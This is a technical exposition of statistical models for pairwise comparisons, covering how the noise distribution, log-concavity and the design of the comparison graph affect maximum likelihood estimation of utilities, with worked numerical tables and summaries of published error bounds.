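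The table classifies seven common distributions for the noise of a single alternative. The middle column gives the logarithm of the density, up to an additive constant.

| Noise of each alternative | Logarithm of the density | Log-concave? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | −x²/2 | Strictly |
| Logistic | −x − 2·log(1 + e^(−x)) | Strictly |
| Gumbel | −x − e^(−x) | Strictly |
| Laplace | x below zero, −x above zero | Yes, but not strictly |
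| Uniform between −a and a | constant inside the range, −∞ outside | Yes, but not strictly |
| Student-t with ν degrees of freedom | −((ν + 1)/2)·log(1 + x²/ν) | No |
| Cauchy | −log(1 + x²) | No |

Log-concave distributions cannot have tails heavier than exponential, as Saumard and Wellner note. This excludes the Student-t distributions, including the Cauchy (one degree of freedom), because their tails shrink only like a power of x. The logarithm of the Student-t density with ν degrees of freedom is concave between −√ν and √ν and convex outside that range. With Cauchy noise, the change comes at ±1. With 30 degrees of freedom, it comes at about ±5.5, so it makes little difference unless the data contain very large upsets.

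Laplace noise gives a unique estimate on a connected graph even though Zhao and Xia's theorem does not cover it. If each alternative has independent Laplace noise of scale 1, the noise difference has density (1 + |x|)·e^(−|x|)/4, which is strictly log-concave. The estimate may not be unique if the noise difference itself has a Laplace distribution, as it does when each alternative has independent exponential noise. Log F is then linear below zero, so the likelihood can be constant around its maximum.

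With uniform noise, a gap of at least 2a makes a win certain. So if D has won all its comparisons with A, the likelihood has a maximum but not a unique one, whereas in Bradley-Terry there is no maximum.

### Two upsets

Suppose we already know the utilities of two alternatives, a weak one at −5 and a strong one at +5. A new alternative loses to the weak one and beats the strong one. If its utility is x, the likelihood is

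L(x) = F(−5 − x) · F(x − 5).

The results conflict, and the estimate depends on the tails of F. The next table gives the likelihood at three values of x, relative to its value at x = 0.

| Choice function F | x = 0 | x = 5 | x = 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Laplace | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

The likelihood is symmetric, so the values at −5 and −6.9 are the same.

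With a logistic F, the likelihood has a single peak at 0. With a Laplace F, the likelihood is constant between −5 and 5, so every utility in that range maximises it. With a standard Cauchy F, the likelihood has two equal peaks of 0.0226 at about −6.9 and 6.9. Between them it falls to its lowest value, 0.0039, at 0, and it is 0.0159 at 5.

At x = 0, we have to explain two upsets of size 5. At x = 5, the win over the strong alternative was an even contest, which leaves a single upset of size 10. With an exponential tail, these two explanations are equally likely, because only the total size of the upsets matters. With tails that fall off faster, two moderate upsets are more likely than one large one. With a Cauchy tail, doubling the size of an upset only roughly halves its probability, so one large upset is much more likely than two moderate ones. The likelihood is therefore higher when one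 result is normal and the other is a large upset, but the data don't determine which result was the upset.

A hill-climbing algorithm applied to the Cauchy likelihood ends at −6.9 and ranks the new alternative last if it starts at −1, but ends at 6.9 and ranks it first if it starts at 1. Running the algorithm from several starting points would find both peaks here, but with many unknown utilities we could not be sure of finding every peak.

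Although the Laplace plateau makes the estimate non-unique, every maximiser on it puts the new alternative between the other two, except at the ends, where the new alternative ties with one of them. More generally, Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that if the log-likelihood is concave and no maximiser contains a tie, all maximisers give the same order. If two maximisers gave different orders, two alternatives would tie somewhere on the line segment between them, and by concavity every point on that segment is also a maximiser.

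The same paper lists Cauchy noise among the examples its results cover. The theorem on bounded maximisers does cover it, since both peaks are finite, but the theorem on concavity does not, because it requires log-concave noise and Cauchy noise is not log-concave.

The estimate can be imprecise even when the likelihood has a single peak. At x = 3, the logistic likelihood is still 89% of its maximum, because large utility gaps provide little information.

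### More comparisons remove the false peaks

The utilities are still identified even though the Cauchy likelihood has two peaks. F is strictly increasing, so the exact probabilities on a connected graph determine every gap, and maximum likelihood finds the right gaps if there are enough comparisons of each pair in the graph.

Consider a pair in which i beats j with true probability p. If a model gives this result probability q, the expected log-likelihood per comparison is

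p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q).

By Gibbs' inequality, this is largest when q = p, whatever the shape of F. The true utilities give the right probability for every pair at once, so they maximise the expected log-likelihood. If the graph is connected, they are the only utilities that do, up to adding the same constant to all of them. Makur and Singh use Gibbs' inequality to show that when their null hypothesis is true, the best-fitting utilities are the true ones.

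The expected log-likelihood also has no local maxima below its global maximum. For a single pair, it rises as the fitted gap approaches the true gap and falls as the fitted gap moves past it. Along any straight line away from the true utilities, each compared gap either stays correct or moves steadily further from its true value, so the expected log-likelihood falls all the way. This holds for both Cauchy and normal noise, provided that the fitted model has the right F.

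For a fixed set of alternatives with utilities in a bounded range, the average log-likelihood per comparison approaches its expected value over the whole range as the number of comparisons for each compared pair grows, so the highest peak in that range approaches the true utilities. In the example, if the new alternative's true utility is 0, it beats the weak alternative 94% of the time and loses to the strong one 94% of the time. If it is compared once with each, the chance of two upsets is about 0.4%. If it is compared ten times with each and wins nine against the weak alternative and one against the strong one, the Cauchy likelihood has a single peak at 0.

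This argument needs many comparisons of each pair. If the number of alternatives grows but each pair is compared only a few times, false peaks can persist. Han and colleagues study that case and assume strict log-concavity to prove that the estimates are uniformly consistent.

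## How the tails of the noise limit estimation

Under Bradley-Terry, an alternative whose utility is 8 above another's loses to it about once in 3,000 comparisons. If it wins 100 out of 100 comparisons, the gap may be 8, but a gap of 6 would produce the same record 78% of the time, and a gap of 20 almost always would. Comparisons between very unequal alternatives therefore give little information about the size of the gap. How much they give depends on the tails of the noise difference, meaning how fast the probability of a large difference falls as its size grows.

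### The information in one comparison

Statisticians measure how much a result reveals about an unknown number by its Fisher information. Let x be the utility gap between two alternatives and f the density of the noise difference, which is also the slope of F. The log-likelihood of one result is log F(x) if the better alternative wins and log(1 − F(x)) if it loses. The derivatives with respect to x are f/F and −f/(1 − F), and they measure how strongly each result pulls the estimate up or down. The Fisher information is the average squared derivative:

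I(x) = F·(f/F)² + (1 − F)·(f/(1 − F))² = f(x)² / (F(x)(1 − F(x))).

After n comparisons of the pair, with n large, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n·I(x)).

We can derive the same formula by converting the share of wins into an estimate of the gap. The share has variance F(1 − F)/n, and a small error in the share becomes an error 1/f times as large in the gap. As the gap grows, F(1 − F) shrinks, so the share becomes more precise, but F also flattens, which magnifies the remaining error. With logistic, normal or Cauchy noise, the second effect is larger, so the estimate of the gap becomes less precise.

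For Bradley-Terry, f equals F(1 − F), so the information per comparison is also F(1 − F). When two alternatives have equal utility, this is 0.25, so the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2 after a hundred comparisons.

Han, Tang and Xu (2024) prove in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* that, as the number of alternatives grows, the variance of an alternative's estimated utility approaches one divided by the total information in its comparisons. By this formula, an alternative compared once with each of ten others of equal utility has a standard error of 0.63 under Bradley-Terry. Comparing it with ten more of equal utility would reduce this to 0.45, but comparing it with ten whose utilities are 4 higher or lower would reduce it only to 0.61.

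### Logistic, normal and Cauchy tails

For a large gap, F(x) is close to 1, so I(x) is close to f(x)²/(1 − F(x)). The three distributions then behave very differently:

- With logistic noise, f(x) and 1 − F(x) are both close to e^(−x), so the information also falls like e^(−x).
- With normal noise of standard deviation 1, 1 − F(x) is close to f(x)/x. The information is therefore close to x·f(x), which is proportional to x·e^(−x²/2).
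- With standard Cauchy noise, f(x) is close to 1/(πx²) and 1 − F(x) to 1/(πx), so the information falls only like 1/(πx³).

The next table gives the information in one comparison when all three curves have a slope of 0.25 at zero, so that close contests are equally informative. The normal noise difference then has a standard deviation of 1.60, and the Cauchy one has a scale of 1.27.

| Utility gap | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
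|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.138 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0193 | 0.0060 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.00053 | 0.0019 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.0000028 | 0.00080 |

At a gap of 8, comparisons lose the most information when the noise has the lightest tails. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 comparisons when the alternatives are equal. At a gap of 8, it takes about 5,000 with Cauchy noise, 12,000 with logistic noise and 1.4 million with normal noise. These numbers differ because the weaker alternative wins 5% of the time with Cauchy noise but only once in 3.7 million comparisons with normal noise.

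At gaps of 2 and 4 the order is reversed, and normal noise is the most informative. The normal curve stays steep for longer and then flattens abruptly, whereas the Cauchy curve flattens early but never completely. Normal noise becomes less informative than logistic noise only beyond a gap of about 4.2, where the favourite already wins more than 98% of the time under either model. Light tails therefore make estimation harder only if the data include very unequal pairs.

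### Order and distance

A lopsided result is good evidence of which alternative has the higher utility, even though it is poor evidence of how large the gap is. With logistic noise and a gap of 8, a single comparison gives the right order 99.97% of the time. With a gap of 0.2, the better alternative wins a single comparison 55% of the time, and it wins a majority of a hundred comparisons only about 82% of the time.

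Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, study how many rankings of a fixed set are enough to recover its order, apart from mistakes between alternatives whose utilities differ by less than a tolerance ε. They assume that each alternative's noise has the same log-concave distribution, with a variance of at most V, but they do not assume that we know the distribution. A gap of ε then gives the better alternative a win probability of at least

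1/2 + η/2, where η = min(2/3, ε/√(6V)).

Gumbel noise has variance V = π²/6, so √(6V) = π, and a gap of 1 guarantees a win probability of at least 66%. The exact probability is 73%.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about Q/η² + 1/η rankings, where Q is the largest value of p(1 − p) over all pairs and p is a pair's win probability. Under Bradley-Terry, p(1 − p) is also the Fisher information about the gap, so a larger value makes distances easier to measure even though it makes the order harder to establish. The number of rankings needed falls substantially only if every pair is lopsided, because one close pair brings Q near its maximum of 1/4.

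### Bounded noise

With bounded noise, as in the earlier uniform examples, a large enough gap makes the result certain. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, give the general formula for pairs. If each alternative's noise has distribution function G and density g, then

F(x) = ∫ G(x + z)·g(z) dz.

For noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, this gives F(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²/2 for gaps x between 0 and 1, and the better alternative always wins when the gap is larger than 1.

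Since f(x) = 1 − x here, I(x) simplifies to 2/F(x). The information falls from 4 at a gap of zero to 2 just below a gap of 1, then drops abruptly to zero. These figures are higher than those in the table because the noise is narrower. Just inside the limit, upsets are rare, but their frequency depends strongly on the gap. The weaker alternative wins 2% of the time at a gap of 0.8 and 0.5% at a gap of 0.9.

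Suppose three alternatives have utilities 0, 1.2 and 2.4. Every comparison has a certain outcome, so the exact probabilities determine the order, but they imply only that each gap between neighbours is at least 1. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 would give the same probabilities, and so would 0, 5 and 50.

Now suppose four alternatives a, b, c and d have utilities 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, and we compare the three pairs of neighbours. In each pair, the better alternative wins 92% of the time. Inverting F gives a gap of 1 − √(2 × 0.08) = 0.6 for each pair, and adding the gaps recovers all the utilities up to a common shift. The distance from a to d is therefore exactly 1.8, although a direct comparison would show only that it is at least 1.

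The choice of pairs matters even if the comparison graph is connected. If we compare a with c, a with d, and b with d, the graph is a path through all four alternatives, but every outcome is certain. We learn that c and d rank above a and that d ranks above b. We cannot tell whether c or d is best, or whether a or b is worst.

If the noise is bounded and F is known and strictly increasing inside the limits, we can determine the gaps exactly when the compared pairs with uncertain outcomes connect all the alternatives. The gaps then add up along paths, as before. If these pairs leave the alternatives in separate groups, we can usually shift the utilities in one group slightly without changing any probability, because a certain outcome stays certain as long as the gap remains above the limit. The only exceptions occur when some gaps happen to equal the limit exactly.

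Comparisons whose outcomes are certain can still confine a utility to an interval. Suppose comparisons between neighbours have also shown that a fifth alternative, e, has utility 2.4. If a new alternative always beats a and always loses to e, its utility must be between 1 and 1.4.

### How far apart the utilities may be

With many alternatives, the largest gaps tend to grow as the set does, so a guarantee has to say how much spread it allows. In 2020, Han and colleagues proved such a guarantee for maximum likelihood with strictly log-concave models. Let n be the number of alternatives, p the probability that a given pair meets, and M the utility range. For a large enough n, their bound on the error of the worst-estimated alternative is a constant times

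(D·H/h²) · √(log n/(np)) · log n/log(np).

Here D is the largest derivative of a single result's log-likelihood, and H and h are its largest and smallest curvatures. A small h means that some results leave the likelihood nearly flat.

Under Bradley-Terry, D is at most 1 and the curvature is F(1 − F), which lies between roughly e^(−M) and 1/4. The first factor therefore grows like e^(2M). For the Thurstone model, with M in standard deviations of the noise difference, they give a factor of M·e^(M²). (Their general theorem takes h over gaps up to M + 1, which would add a factor of about e^(2M) for normal noise, but this does not change the leading term of the limit on M.)

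On a dense graph, where p stays fixed, the last fraction approaches 1, so the bound goes to zero if the factor in M grows more slowly than √(n/log n). For Bradley-Terry, 2M must stay below (log n)/2, apart from a smaller term, so M can grow like c log n for any constant c < 1/4. For Thurstone, M² must stay below (log n)/2, so M can grow almost as fast as √((log n)/2).

With 10,000 alternatives, these limits are about 2.3 for Bradley-Terry and 2.1 standard deviations for Thurstone, if we ignore constants and smaller terms. At these limits, the best alternative would beat the worst 91% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 98% under Thurstone. The probability that the worst beats the best is roughly e^(−M) under Bradley-Terry and e^(−M²/2) under Thurstone, so both limits impose nearly the same condition, that this probability stay above about n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Normal noise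 reaches this threshold at a smaller gap only when n is very large.

### Upper bounds and actual errors

These limits describe what one proof guarantees, and estimation can succeed beyond them. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) cites a 2012 result by Yan and colleagues for Bradley-Terry on dense graphs with a factor of only e^M, which lets M grow almost as fast as half of log n.

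A finite estimate exists for even wider ranges. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* shows that Ford's condition holds with high probability on a complete graph if e^M is small compared with n/log n, so M can be almost as large as log n. The expected number of wins is then large even for the worst alternative. For 10,000 alternatives, the three limits correspond to odds of about 10 to 1, 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 for the best against the worst. Li and colleagues remark that win probabilities above 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, are fairly rare in practice.

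The published upper and lower bounds depend differently on M. For well-connected graphs such as the complete graph, the upper bound of Li and colleagues contains e^(2M) and their lower bound contains e^(−M), so the two differ by a factor of e^(3M) and a logarithmic factor. The true worst-case error cannot fall as M grows, because a larger range includes all the utilities that a smaller one allows.

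Much more is known when the range is fixed. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) covers a broad class of log-concave models and measures error with a weighting that depends on the comparison graph. Its upper and lower bounds agree up to constants that depend on the range. *Rank Centrality* (2012) gives bounds for Bradley-Terry that match up to logarithmic factors when the ratio of the highest strength to the lowest is bounded.

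Without a limit on the range, the worst-case expected error is infinite. To prove this, Shah and colleagues consider the event that the better alternative wins every comparison. With m comparisons, this event has probability at least 2^(−m), however close the alternatives are. The results then provide no way to distinguish the true utilities from the same utilities multiplied by a thousand.

Fisher information shows more realistically how the error depends on M. Suppose one alternative lies M below n − 1 others that are all equal, and meets each of them once. Even if we knew the other utilities, the standard error of its estimated utility would be about 1/√(n·I(M)). This error grows with M like e^(M/2) for logistic noise, e^(M²/4)/√M for normal noise and M^(3/2) for Cauchy noise. With 10,000 alternatives, logistic noise and M = 2.3, the standard error is about 0.035. In the same case, the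 upper bound's e^(2M)·√(log n/n) is about 3 before we multiply by the unknown constant, so the bound is not useful.

Maximum likelihood reaches this smaller error if M grows slowly enough. Han and colleagues prove that their 2024 variance formula holds for Bradley-Terry on dense graphs when M stays below a twelfth of log n. On a complete graph, the utilities of any two alternatives differ by at most M, so each comparison provides information of at least about e^(−M), and the standard error of any given alternative's estimated utility is at most about e^(M/2)/√n. These results don't determine the exact dependence on M when M grows faster.

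### Three different failures

Light tails cause saturation, meaning that very unequal pairs almost never produce an upset. The exact probabilities still determine the gap, and the likelihood has a single peak if Ford's condition holds, but estimating a large gap directly takes many comparisons. Adding intermediate opponents helps far more than repeating the direct comparison. With normal noise, measuring a gap of 8 directly to within a standard error of 0.5 takes 1.4 million comparisons. If three other alternatives divide the gap into four steps of 2, about 116 comparisons per step are enough, or fewer than 500 in total. Accordingly, the upper bound of Li and colleagues depends mainly on the largest gap between compared alternatives, which can be much smaller than M.

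When noise is bounded, a gap between two alternatives that exceeds the limit makes the outcome certain, so even comparing them an unlimited number of times cannot measure the gap. To measure it, we need either a chain of pairs with uncertain outcomes linking them, or a measured advantage that can make the outcome uncertain again, such as the head start in Song and colleagues' model.

Heavy tails limit estimation because the likelihood can have several peaks, as with Cauchy noise in the previous section. Very unequal pairs still produce upsets, which carry information about the gap in utility.

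A different estimator avoids the problem. Wang, Pan and Yan (2025), in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects*, choose the utilities that make each alternative's expected wins equal its actual wins. Maximum likelihood does the same for Bradley-Terry but generally not for other models. If F is strictly increasing and the comparison graph is connected, the equations have at most one solution up to a common shift, even if F is not log-concave. They set the slopes of a function to zero, and that function is convex because its curvature depends only on f, which is never negative. In the example where the Cauchy likelihood had two peaks, the new alternative had won one of two comparisons, against opponents at −5 and 5. Matching its expected wins to its one actual win gives a single estimate of 0.

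Wang and colleagues prove uniform consistency for a known, smooth, symmetric F without assuming log-concavity. Let b₀ and b₁ be the smallest and largest slopes of F over the relevant gaps, and b₂ a bound on its second derivative. On a dense random graph, the error of the worst-estimated alternative is of order

(b₁²/b₀³) · √(log n/n),

provided that b₁⁴·b₂/b₀⁶ is small compared with √(n/log n). Their worked example is the Thurstone model, but Cauchy noise also meets the conditions if the utility range is bounded. The Cauchy slope falls only like 1/M², so the error factor grows like M⁶, compared with e^(3M) for Bradley-Terry in the same theorem. The range can even grow with n, though only more slowly than n^(1/24), which is less than 1.5 for 10,000 alternatives.

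Win totals use the data less efficiently than the likelihood when the noise is not logistic, because they ignore which opponents an alternative has beaten. With Cauchy noise on the scale used in the table, the earlier alternative with ten equal opponents has a standard error of 0.63. Adding ten opponents at a distance of 8 raises the standard error to 0.67 by the variance formula of Wang and colleagues, if we ignore the error in the alternative that serves as the origin. Upsets against these added opponents make the win total more variable, but the expected number of wins against them hardly depends on the utility we want to estimate.

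## How many comparisons are needed, and between which items

If we know F, a path through n alternatives identifies every utility gap with n − 1 pairs. But with a finite number of comparisons, some connected graphs give much more accurate estimates than others, and very sparse ones may give no finite estimate. Most of the theory starts with pairs chosen at random, because then only the number of pairs remains to be chosen.

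### Random pairs and connectivity

Suppose we compare each pair of the n alternatives with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Each alternative is then compared with about np others. The probability that it is compared with none is about e^(−np), so we expect about n·e^(−np) isolated alternatives.

Suppose each pair of n alternatives is compared independently with probability p, so that each alternative has about np opponents on average. If np equals c·log n, with natural logarithms, the expected number of alternatives with no opponent is about n^(1−c), which grows with n if c is below 1 and shrinks to zero if c is above 1. For 10,000 alternatives, log n is 9.2, and the expected number with no opponent is about 100 if they average 4.6 opponents each, 1 if they average 9.2, and 0.0001 if they average 18.4. When n is large, the random graph of comparisons is therefore almost certainly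 disconnected if p is clearly below log n/n, and no estimator can then place all the alternatives on one scale. If p is clearly above log n/n, the graph is almost certainly connected, because larger separate groups disappear before the last isolated alternatives do as p increases.

When pairs are chosen at random, the threshold for connecting 10,000 alternatives is about 46,000 pairs, compared with 9,999 for a path. Random selection needs more because many alternatives get a tenth opponent before others get their first.

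A finite Bradley-Terry estimate requires even more pairs, because Ford's condition fails if any alternative is unbeaten or winless. If all alternatives are equal and each pair meets at most once, each alternative is unbeaten with probability about e^(−np/2), where np is the average number of opponents. With an average of 9.2 opponents, about 100 of 10,000 alternatives are unbeaten and another 100 are winless. To avoid this, np has to exceed 2·log n, which is 18.4 for 10,000 alternatives. Unequal alternatives need more opponents, since the best ones rarely lose.

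Han and colleagues (2020) check every way of splitting the alternatives into two groups. A group of r alternatives has about r·np comparisons with the rest, so the chance that all of them go one way falls exponentially with r. If each alternative has enough opponents, this chance falls faster than the number of possible groups grows, so a group that wins or loses all its comparisons with the rest is most likely a single alternative.

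Real datasets can be close to this limit. Fang and colleagues list a chess dataset with 65,000 games among 8,600 players. That is about 15 games per player, while 2·log n is 18. Even if all the players were equal and met at random, we would expect four or five to be unbeaten.

### Uniform consistency

A rough calculation shows how accurate the worst estimate can be. Under Bradley-Terry, an alternative with np equal opponents has a standard error of about 2/√(np). The largest of n roughly normal errors is about √(2·log n) standard errors, so the worst error is about

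2·√(2·log n/(np)).

With 10,000 alternatives, this is 0.09 if every pair is compared once and 0.86 if each alternative is compared with 100 others. It goes to zero only if np grows faster than log n.

Proving such a result requires handling a number of unknowns that grows with the data. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved one for the Bradley-Terry model when every pair is compared the same fixed number of times. They contrast this case with a well-known problem of Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, in which the number of unknowns also grows with the data but maximum likelihood is not consistent. When every pair is compared, each new alternative adds one unknown but brings comparisons with all the existing alternatives, so the data grow much faster than the unknowns.

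Yan, Yang and Xu (2012), in *Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, allowed some pairs to go uncompared, but the number of compared pairs still had to grow like n². Han and colleagues' 2020 result for strictly log-concave models requires far fewer. For Thurstone's model, it was the first bound on the errors of individual alternatives. If the utility range stays bounded, maximum likelihood is uniformly consistent when p, the probability that a pair is compared, is at least of order (log n)³/n. With 10,000 alternatives and a constant of 1, each alternative would face about 781 opponents on average, instead of 9,999.

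Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, lowered the requirement for Bradley-Terry to a constant times log n/n, the order of the connectivity threshold. Their bound on the worst error has the same form as the rough calculation, a constant times √(log n/(np)). If np is only a fixed multiple of log n, this bound stays constant, and uniform consistency then requires the number of comparisons per pair to grow.

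The proof refits the model after leaving out one alternative and all its comparisons. The new estimates of that alternative's opponents do not depend on its results, so we can analyse the error in its estimated utility almost as if we knew the opponents' utilities. The proof then shows that leaving out one alternative barely changes the other estimates. The same paper shows that maximum likelihood is optimal for finding the k best alternatives, while the spectral method, which ranks alternatives by a random walk on the results, has a worse error rate.

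### The chaining argument

Han and colleagues' 2020 proof uses a different method, which also works for models other than Bradley-Terry. Let e_i be the error in the estimated utility of alternative i, and let a and b be the alternatives with the highest and lowest errors. The aim is to show that e_a and e_b are close, but in a sparse graph a and b have probably never been compared with each other.

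The argument is simplest for Bradley-Terry, where each alternative's fitted expected wins equal its actual wins:

1. The actual wins of a differ from their true expected number only by chance, by at most about √(np·log n). If many of a's opponents had much lower errors than a, the fitted model would predict too many wins for a. Most of a's opponents must therefore have errors close to e_a.
2. The same reasoning applies to each of those opponents. Some of their own opponents may have higher errors than they do, but none can have a higher error than a, so a slightly wider tolerance is enough.
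3. Each round adds most of the opponents of the alternatives already in the group. In a random graph, a small group's opponents are mostly different alternatives, so the group grows by a factor of roughly np per round. It contains more than half of all alternatives after at most about 2·log n/log(np) rounds.
4. A second group grows from b in the same way. Two groups that each contain more than half the alternatives must overlap, and any alternative in both has an error close to e_a and to e_b.

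In other strictly log-concave models, the derivative of the log-likelihood takes the place of the difference between actual and expected wins.

The number of rounds explains both the factor log n/log(np) in the previous section's error bound for this result and the cube in the density (log n)³/n. At that density, the bound is of order 1/log log n, which goes to zero so slowly that halving its value at 10,000 alternatives would require about 10³⁷ alternatives.

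### Simulated errors at three densities

Actual errors fall much faster than that. Han and colleagues simulated six sizes from 2,000 to 12,000 alternatives, with utilities drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1, and repeated each setting 300 times. They used Davidson's model, which extends Bradley-Terry to allow draws, and a model in which each comparison gives a normally distributed margin of victory. Each pair met with probability 1/2, √((log n)³/n) or (log n)³/n.

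The worst error fell as n grew in both models and at all three densities. It fell most slowly at the lowest density, where the average alternative had 439 comparisons when n was 2,000 and 829 when n was 12,000.

In another test, with p = log n/n, no estimate existed. At this density, a large random graph is connected only about 37% of the time. An estimate in Davidson's model also requires each alternative to have at least one draw or loss. With 2,000 equally strong alternatives and draws as likely as wins, about 13 would have neither.

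### Comparisons as resistors

In a random graph, every pair is equally likely to be compared, which is rarely true of real schedules. An analogy with electrical networks lets us calculate the accuracy for any graph. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) builds on earlier work that uses this analogy.

If we treat each comparison as a resistor between two alternatives, the effective resistance between i and j is the resistance of the single resistor that could replace the whole network between them. It equals the voltage difference between i and j when one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j.

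The variances of estimated gaps combine like resistances. If we estimate the gap from A to C through B, the variances of the two steps add up, like resistors in series. If two separate routes connect A to C, the best weighted average of the two estimates has a precision (one divided by the variance) equal to the sum of their precisions, like resistors in parallel. Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison provides information F(1 − F), so its resistance is 1/(F(1 − F)), which is 4 for two equal alternatives and 9.5 for a utility gap of 2. For large samples, the variance of an estimated gap is approximately the effective resistance between the two alternatives.

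The spectral gap, written λ₂, describes the network as a whole. Let m_ij be the number of comparisons between i and j, and give each alternative a voltage v_i so that the voltages average zero. Then λ₂ is the smallest possible value of

Σ m_ij·(v_i − v_j)² / Σ v_i²,

where the upper sum runs over all pairs and the lower one over all alternatives. The upper sum is the power that the network uses at these voltages if every comparison is a resistor of 1. If the graph is disconnected, we can hold each part at its own voltage without any current, so λ₂ is zero. If only a few comparisons link two large parts, little current flows between them and λ₂ is small. Mathematicians define λ₂ equivalently as the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph Laplacian.

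### Five schedules with 4,950 comparisons

With 4,950 comparisons, we can compare every pair of 100 equal alternatives once, or arrange the alternatives on a path and compare each pair of neighbours 50 times.

In the complete graph, current from i to j flows through the direct resistor of 4 and 98 two-step routes, each with a resistance of 8. By symmetry, no current flows between the intermediate alternatives, so the effective resistance is 1/(1/4 + 98/8) = 0.08. The estimated gap between any two alternatives therefore has a standard error of √0.08, or about 0.28.

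On the path, 50 comparisons per link give each link a resistance of 4/50 = 0.08. The 99 links between the ends have a total resistance of 7.92, so the estimated gap between the ends has a standard error of √7.92 ≈ 2.8. The table also shows three other schedules.

| Schedule | Compared pairs | Comparisons per pair | Standard error, compared pairs | Standard error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
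| Complete graph | 4,950 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Star | 99 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Two complete groups of 50, joined by one pair | 2,451 | 2 within groups, 50 for the joining pair | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Cycle | 100 | 49 or 50 | 0.28 | 1.42 |
| Path | 99 | 50 | 0.28 | 2.81 |

The standard errors for compared pairs are all the same because, in any connected network of equal resistors, the effective resistances across the resistors add up to n − 1 times the resistance of one of them. With 4,950 comparisons and resistors of 4, the average effective resistance is always 4 × 99/4,950 = 0.08. The choice of schedule therefore cannot improve the average accuracy for compared pairs, but it strongly affects the accuracy for pairs that never meet.

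Accuracy for those pairs depends on having many short routes between the two items. The cycle adds one link to the path, which halves the worst standard error because every pair is then connected by two routes instead of one. The two groups give accurate estimates only because the pair joining them is compared 50 times. If it were compared twice, like the other pairs, the worst standard error would be 1.47.

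Routes between alternatives can be short even when relatively few pairs are compared. If each alternative is compared with ten randomly chosen others, about ten times each, the standard error for a typical pair is about 0.30, almost as low as in the complete graph.

For graphs in which each pair meets at most once, the 2026 paper approximates the effective resistance between i and j, with unit resistors, as 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i and d_j are their numbers of opponents and λ₂ is large. If all alternatives have equal utility, the standard error of the estimated gap between i and j is about 2·√(1/d_i + 1/d_j). For an alternative with 25 opponents and one with 400, the standard error is about 0.41, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the alternative with 25. Once a graph is well connected, the best way to improve the estimate of a gap is therefore to add comparisons for whichever of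 the two alternatives has fewer.

### The best error that any method can guarantee

The resistor calculation describes maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry in large samples, and another estimator or model might be less sensitive to the graph. Shah and colleagues address this possibility with minimax bounds, which are bounds on the smallest worst-case error any estimator can guarantee. They consider log-concave models with a known F, a bounded utility range and a schedule of N comparisons fixed in advance. They measure the expected total squared error over all n utilities.

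This error is at least a constant times n²/N on every graph. Maximum likelihood reaches that order on the complete graph, the star, the complete bipartite graph and expanders, which are sparse graphs without bottlenecks. When comparisons are spread evenly over the edges of a path, a cycle or two complete graphs joined by one edge, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least order n³/N.

Shah and colleagues' upper bound for the same three graphs is n⁴/N, which leaves a gap of a factor of n. They conjecture that the true error is proportional to the average effective resistance, which would give n³/N. The example with 100 equal alternatives agrees with this conjecture, with a total squared error of about 4 for the complete graph and 133 for the path, a ratio of 34. In their simulations with Thurstone data, errors were also lowest for the complete graph and the star and highest for the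 path and the joined groups.

When the number of comparisons is limited, the recommended design is an expander graph in which each alternative is compared with few others, because the complete graph on n alternatives needs at least n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair.

The star does well here only because F is known. Under the weaker assumptions of Pananjady and colleagues, estimates from a star are hardly better than guesses.

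### An error bound for any comparison graph

Shah and colleagues bound only the total error. The theorem that Han and colleagues published in October 2026 bounds the error for every pair at once, for Bradley-Terry on any fixed comparison graph. It has two conditions:

- the utility range M stays bounded as n grows
- λ₂ grows faster than (log n)²

For large n, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², a unique finite estimate then exists, and the error in every estimated gap u_i − u_j is at most a constant times

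√(R(i,j)·log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

Here R(i,j) is the effective resistance between i and j, and the constant depends only on M.

The first term is essentially the standard error for that pair, with a factor of √(log n) so that the bound holds for all pairs at once. The second term is the same for every pair and comes from the curvature of the logistic function. The proof takes one step of Newton's method from the true utilities towards the maximum of the likelihood. If the log-likelihood were exactly quadratic, this step would end at the estimate, and the first term would cover the whole error. The second term bounds the remaining distance from the end of the step to the estimate. An earlier analysis by Chen in 2023 tracked an algorithm from the true utilities to the estimate, and needed an extra condition on the graph that can be hard to check.

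The condition on λ₂ is sufficient but not always necessary. On a path, maximum likelihood estimates the difference across each link from that link's share of wins alone, so the error in the estimated difference between the two ends is a sum of independent errors. This error goes to zero if the number of comparisons per link grows faster than n, but the theorem requires that number to grow faster than n²·(log n)². With 100 alternatives, λ₂ reaches (log n)² only at about 21,500 comparisons per link, although 4,950 already give a standard error of 0.28 for the difference between the ends.

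### Uneven random schedules

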